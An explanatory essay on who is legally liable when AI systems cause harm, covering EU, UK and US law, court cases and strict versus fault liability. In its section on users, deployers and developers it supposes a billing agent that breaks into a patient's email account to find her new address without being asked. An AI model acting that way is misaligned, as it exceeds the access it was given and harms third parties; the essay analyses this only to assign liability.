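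Even if the defendant was careless, the family has to prove that the carelessness caused the harm. Courts usually require the claimant to show that, more likely than not, the harm would have been avoided without the carelessness. This rule can produce odd results when the evidence is statistical. The hospitals that turned down follow-up calls missed 100 emergencies, 30 of which the calls would have caught in time. Each family can show only a 30 per cent chance that a call would have helped, so every family loses and the hospitals pay nothing. If the calls would have caught 70, every family would win, and the hospitals would pay for all 100 harms after causing about 70.

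Some American states let patients claim for the lost chance itself. At €500,000 for each death, the hospitals would then owe

100 × 0.3 × €500,000 = €15 million,

which is what they would pay if someone could identify the 30 people and compensate them in full. English courts have refused to do this in medical cases.

Strict product liability would let the family sue the firm without proving that it was careless. They would still have to prove a defect, which usually means that the product was less safe than the public may reasonably expect. A tool that misses 2 per cent of patients with chest pain may well meet that standard. The firm would defend the tool's 40 per cent miss rate for atypical heart attacks by saying that these are difficult for anyone to detect. That defence is strong if nurses working alone miss 45 per cent of them and weak if they miss 15 per cent, so the family would need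 evidence about nurses as well as the tool.

The vicarious liability claim would probably fail. The hospital is liable for the nurse's wrongs, but she committed none if she reasonably relied on a tool whose weakness she did not know about. Nor is the hospital vicariously liable for the tool's error, because a program is not a legal person and cannot commit a legal wrong. A hospital that replaces a nurse with software therefore has one less source of liability. Some legal systems compensate by imposing duties that a hospital cannot delegate, which make it liable for careless treatment whoever provides it.

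### The European Union's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) rewrites the EU's strict liability rules to account for software. According to its recitals, AI systems count as products even when customers use them through the cloud, and the companies that provide them count as manufacturers. The directive applies to products that firms place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (corrected in May 2026 from 9 December). Older products remain under the 1985 directive, and lawyers have disputed whether it covers software.

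Suppose the triage firm first sells its tool in 2027. Once the family shows that its claim is plausible, a court must order the firm to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. The court can require the firm to present that evidence in a form the family can understand, even if this means compiling new documents. It can also protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who attends a hearing. If the firm does not disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the tool was defective.

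The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned, like a glass bottle that explodes in normal use, or if the firm broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, such as a rule that requires logs. The EU AI Act's logging rule will not apply to the tool until December 2027. Once the family has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the death if that kind of death is typical of the defect. A death from an untreated heart attack after a "not urgent" rating seems to qualify.

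A further presumption deals with opacity. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult after disclosure, the family only has to show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely. They don't have to explain how the AI system works to convince the court of the difficulty. This presumption will help most in countries where courts normally demand a high degree of probability. The firm can rebut any of these presumptions, so it still has a defence if its test results are good.

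The other parties are in very different positions:

- The laboratory made a component, and can be liable if the model was itself defective. It escapes if the defect came from the design of the firm's product, and the firm's choice of tuning records may count as that.
- The data company could argue that it sold information, which the recitals exclude from the definition of a product. The family would answer that a component can be "any item", including an intangible one, that a manufacturer integrates into a product. It is unclear whether a dataset remains part of a tool that only learned from it.
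- The hospital is not a manufacturer merely because it uses the tool. It becomes one if it substantially modifies the tool outside the firm's control and then puts it into service.

If several of these parties are liable, the family can claim the full amount from any of them, and whoever pays can seek a contribution from the others. No contract can take away the family's claim. The tool could still be defective even if the firm told every hospital about its 40 per cent miss rate, since according to the recitals a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect.

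As long as the firm can update the tool, it cannot escape liability for a software defect by arguing that the defect appeared after the sale, and it can also be liable for failing to supply an update needed for safety. But releasing a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective. This rule is sensible, because otherwise firms would have a reason not to improve their products.

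The directive does not cover every harm that leaves nobody to blame. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. The firm could use this defence in the version of the case where an unknown reaction between two medicines altered the woman's symptoms. The test is objective, so the defence would not help a firm that failed to look.

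In Matthias's example, by contrast, the manufacturer designed its elevators to change their own settings. Under the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product to be able to develop unexpected behaviour is liable if that behaviour is harmful, which removes much of the manufacturer's excuse. The executive would still get nothing for his missed meeting, because the directive compensates people only for death and injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data they do not use for work. It does not cover financial loss alone, discrimination or breaches of privacy.

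### National laws and the withdrawn directive

Each member state must write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before that deadline, the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three countries that had done so (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven in early stages and five with no known progress. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, but that Austria's government had still not put a bill to parliament by 4 December.

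A claimant can suffer when a state is late in implementing a directive, because a directive binds states and generally gives people no claim against a private company. The national court must interpret existing law to fit the directive as far as it can. If that fails, the family may have to seek compensation from the state for its delay.

Even countries that implement the directive on time will differ. Finland does not allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, so the family in the version with the two medicines might win there and lose in Germany. Finland and Sweden have also proposed a lower threshold for the presumption that applies in technically difficult cases. Reed Smith points out that the directive does not expressly permit this, so a court may have to decide whether it is lawful.

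The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. The directive would have covered fault-based claims, including those against deployers and those for harms such as discrimination. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presumed carelessness if a defendant refused. If a claimant proved that the defendant was at fault, and it was reasonably likely that the fault had influenced the AI system's output, a court would have presumed that it had. For example, if a hospital had switched off the field for recording nausea, against the firm's instructions, the family would not have had to show what the model would have done with that field.

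The proposal would have helped less in the triage case than it appears, because it was not meant for cases where a person makes the final decision on an AI system's advice. The nurse's presence might have put the case outside the law's scope, even though she had little chance of catching the error.

In October 2026, amid renewed calls for liability rules, Jahangir discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers disagree about bringing the rules back. The new directive already covers AI systems that injure people, and it also covers the exploding phone charger that one Green member said nobody would call innovative. The case for another law is stronger when an AI system unfairly refuses someone a job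 or a loan.

### The United Kingdom's legal statement

The United Kingdom has chosen to rely on existing law. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group chaired by a senior judge and supported by the Ministry of Justice, published the final version of its legal statement on AI harms on 7 July 2026 (Fountain Court, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). The statement covers unintended harms under the private law of England and Wales. It concludes that English law can largely deal with them without a special regime (SCL, *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*, 2026). The statement does not bind courts, but judges and lawyers may well consult it.

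The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's draft defined AI as autonomous technology. CMS's *UKJT consultation* explains that this covered systems with opaque reasoning, outputs that can't be predicted from their inputs, and limited user control. Matthias thought these features left nobody responsible. According to Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, the taskforce considers developers and deployers likely to be liable for harm from an AI system that acts autonomously, unless the harm was unforeseeable. It considers them unlikely to be liable when criminals misuse a system, unless the system was obviously dangerous.

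The exception for unforeseeable harm gives judges a lot of discretion. English courts usually ask only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable. A missed emergency is plainly a foreseeable harm from a triage tool, even if the firm did not foresee the pattern of symptoms in a particular missed heart attack. It is less clear what the general kind of harm would be when a general-purpose agent breaks into a stranger's computer. As more such incidents become public, developers will find it harder to call the next one unforeseeable.

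The final statement describes alternatives to the usual causation test. A court may ask whether a defendant materially contributed to the damage. In exceptional cases it may ask only whether the defendant materially increased the risk, as the House of Lords did in 2002 for workers with an asbestos-related cancer who could not tell which employer's fibres had caused it. Courts have kept that exception narrow, so relying on it would be risky for the triage family.

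Strict liability is less certain in Britain than in the European Union. The British statute, from 1987, defines a product as goods or electricity, so a firm that supplies its AI tool through the cloud could argue that it supplies neither.

The statement also discusses liability for not using AI, according to 5RB's *Liability for AI harms legal statement published* (2026). If a triage tool reliably halves the number of missed emergencies, a hospital that refuses to buy one may eventually face claims from the families of patients whose emergencies its nurses missed.

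### Defendants who blame the AI

Courts and tribunals have already heard several versions of the argument that an AI system, rather than the company using it, was responsible. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that passengers could claim a bereavement discount after they had travelled. The airline's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia took the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal rejected that argument. It held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation without needing an explanation of how the chatbot produced its answer, because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its answers accurate.

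*AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a German ruling from June 2026 that held Google liable for the AI summaries it shows with search results. Google had tried to shift responsibility to its users, arguing that they could check the answers and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court treated the summaries as the company's own statements. This makes sense, because Google's system writes new sentences and does not merely link to someone else's.

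The ruling could be expensive if it survives. Schneier estimates that 16,000 mistaken summaries appear every second, based on an error rate of about 10 per cent and more than five trillion searches a year. That is too high, because it assumes that every search produces a summary. He also accepts that most of the errors are harmless, but if even one in ten thousand were harmful, there would be more than 100,000 of those a day.

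In *Mobley v. Workday*, an American job applicant brought discrimination claims against Workday, whose software had screened his applications to many employers. Workday replied that the employers made the hiring decisions. In 2024 a federal judge let the claims proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly given it the task of rejecting candidates. She saw no reason to treat a decision by software differently from a decision by a person. In 2025 she allowed older applicants to join a collective claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated, but they show that a developer can face a claim directly even when another company used its product.

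Lawsuits over deaths that followed chatbot conversations rely mainly on product liability and negligence. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother alleged that a companion chatbot had contributed to her 14-year-old son's suicide in 2024. The company argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument at such an early stage and let product liability claims about the app's design proceed. She also let claims continue against Google, which had allegedly supplied a component. Both companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with this family and several others, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

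The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in 2025, brought similar claims against OpenAI. The company denied causing his death and argued that he had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms. Florida's attorney general has also sued OpenAI for product liability, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026).

So far, companies have had little success in blaming the system, and they now tend to dispute causation or blame the user. But in all these cases the claimants knew whose system it was and what it had said or done, so we can learn less from these cases about an agent that harms a stranger while doing something nobody asked for.

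### American law on agents that nobody told to do harm

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The law doesn't create a new claim, and defendants can still dispute causation, foreseeability and how much others were at fault. In a Californian triage case, the firm could argue that it had tested the tool properly, but not that the tool had made its own decision.

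The federal government also prefers lawsuits to new rules. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed when creators are liable for what they build. That policy depends on existing law making them liable, and legal experts doubt that it does. The main federal law against hacking requires proof of intent, which is hard to attribute to an agent acting on its own. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, fears that an agent could do something that would be criminal if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

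Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, calls for changes that would hold AI companies responsible for how their systems behave. Negligence law does not require intent, so "no one could be liable" is probably too strong for civil claims. But Weil has identified a real problem, because a company that took reasonable care would not be negligent, and a person harmed by its AI agent might have no other claim.

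Members of Congress have proposed different remedies, none of which is law. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would hold a developer liable for failing to reasonably restrict its models' hacking ability. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would make a developer pay for harm even if it had been careful. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The choice between these proposals matters most to people harmed by an agent whose developer was careful, because they could well lose under the senators' bill but would win under Trahan's.

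### User, deployer or model developer

Suppose a clinic uses an AI agent to collect unpaid bills. A receptionist asks it to find a patient who has moved, and it breaks into the patient's email account to get her new address. The receptionist, the clinic and the company that trained the model all contributed to the break-in, but none of them wanted it.

The argument for holding the receptionist liable is that she gave the instruction. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes autonomy over goals, which only the user has, from autonomy over solutions, which the user hands to the agent. The receptionist chose a harmless goal, and holding her liable for the agent's method would be fair only if she had reason to expect it.

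Schneier would hold the clinic liable. He thinks the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, just as contracts signed by a company's human agents bind the company. Otherwise companies could escape liability by replacing employees with software. This is a good argument, and the rule also suits the patient, who knows the clinic and may never have heard of the model's developer. But as Reed and colleagues note, the law does not hold people responsible for every act of an agent or failure of a machine. Liability usually depends on what they could foresee and what precautions they took. A small clinic could foresee very little about a model it cannot test.

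The developer knows the model's general failures and trained the tendencies that produced the break-in, though it does not know how each customer will use the model. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds gaps in liability for agents, especially among model developers. Reed and colleagues, writing about regulation, would keep the main responsibility with the business that uses the AI and give the other parties a share based on their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm.

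*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a Harvard group's proposal to treat AI systems as medieval English law treated dogs. The owner of a low-risk system pays for its mistakes, and the owner of a dangerous one also faces closer regulation. The group puts systems that prioritise emergency patients in the second category, where both hospitals and manufacturers can be liable. Dangerous agents that nobody owns are like wolves. The comparison helps with owners' liability but barely covers breeders', and an AI developer shapes a model's temperament much more than a breeder shapes a dog's and can change it after the sale.

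It seems best to let the patient claim in full from either the clinic or the developer, and let those two divide the cost afterwards. She should not have to work out whether the clinic's settings or the model's training mattered more. The clinic would still need some protection when the cost is divided, because developers write the contracts. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. The new European directive would not help those customers, because it makes whoever sells an agent under its own brand strictly liable for injuries but not for lost money.

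A user's permission is not always enough when an AI agent's actions affect a third party. In March 2026 a federal court blocked a Perplexity agent that logged in to people's Amazon accounts at their request. According to PYMNTS, the court found that the agent also needed Amazon's permission. The case went to an appeals court.

### Strict liability or fault

The main argument for strict liability is that it works even when outsiders cannot tell careful firms from careless ones. In the earlier example, a firm that can hide its carelessness half the time saves money by skipping a $1 million test that would prevent $1.5 million of harm. Under strict liability, the firm pays the $1.5 million however well it hides its carelessness, so it runs the test. Paying is not an admission of fault, so a careful firm can be made to pay without being blamed. But the firm pays only if victims sue. If half of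 them never learn that software was involved, its expected cost falls to $0.75 million and it again skips the test.

Strict liability can also spread losses. Take the hospitals whose triage tool misses 100 emergencies a year among 200,000 patients, and suppose that each miss costs €500,000 in compensation. If the firm had to pay for every miss and passed the cost on, the price would rise by

100 × €500,000 / 200,000 = €250 per patient.

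Most people would probably prefer a certain cost of €250 to a one in 2,000 chance of bearing such a loss alone.

Strict liability could also hold back a good product in this example. If nurses without the tool would miss 200 emergencies, and hospitals pay only for the careless misses, the tool could look more expensive than the nurses even though it halves the harm. Requiring victims to prove a defect reduces this danger, because a tool that is much safer than the alternative is less likely to count as defective, but it also leaves some victims with nothing. A public scheme that compensates injured patients whether a person or a program made the mistake would favour neither. New Zealand has had a no-fault scheme for accidents since 1974.

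Insurance works well for losses like the 100 missed emergencies, because their number hardly changes from year to year. It works less well when one faulty update can harm patients in every hospital on the same day, or when a model does something new and insurers have no record to base a price on. Insurers can improve safety by charging careless firms more, but only if they can tell which firms are careless.

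Neither rule works properly against a firm that cannot pay. Suppose a developer worth €20 million runs a 10 per cent risk of causing €200 million of harm. The expected harm is €20 million. But the developer can lose no more than it owns, so its own expected loss is

0.1 × €20 million = €2 million.

A developer can lose no more than it owns, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on a precaution, even one that would spare other people ten times as much. Compulsory insurance would help up to the limit of the policy. The European Union's directive also lets countries set up funds for victims when the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist, preferably without public money. The threat of having to pay damages does little to deter a catastrophe that no insurer could cover. In a 2024 paper, Weil proposed punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have become disasters,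 so that developers would pay for such risks while they still could. Courts would have to estimate how close each case came to disaster, and safety rules and the power to stop a project seem more dependable for those risks.

Strict liability has the better case for commercial products that injure people, provided courts compare those products with realistic alternatives. A fault rule better suits deployers such as the clinic, at least for failures they could not have detected.

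### Payment without an answer

Some people object that legal liability doesn't amount to moral accountability. A company can treat damages as a routine expense and pay them without explaining its conduct or admitting that it did wrong. The settlements over chatbot deaths, for example, ended the families' claims without a trial at which executives would have had to justify the design in public. Strict liability may make this problem worse, because a court that doesn't have to decide whether anyone was careless may never hear what the engineers knew.

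Payment and explanation are different things, as the objection says, but a lawsuit can produce both. A court can order the triage firm to disclose its test results in a form the family can follow, and will presume a defect if the firm refuses. That is harder to ignore than a letter from the family asking why the tool rated the woman not urgent. Even under strict liability, the court still has to examine what went wrong with the tool, which may reveal who was at fault. The money also matters to a family that has lost an income.

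This reply depends on the case reaching disclosure, and most civil cases settle. A family that needs money for the rent may have to agree to silence to get a settlement. Legislators could change that by refusing to enforce settlement terms that hide safety information. The firm could still settle, but it could no longer buy the family's silence about the 40 per cent, and other hospitals using the tool would learn which patients to send straight to a doctor.
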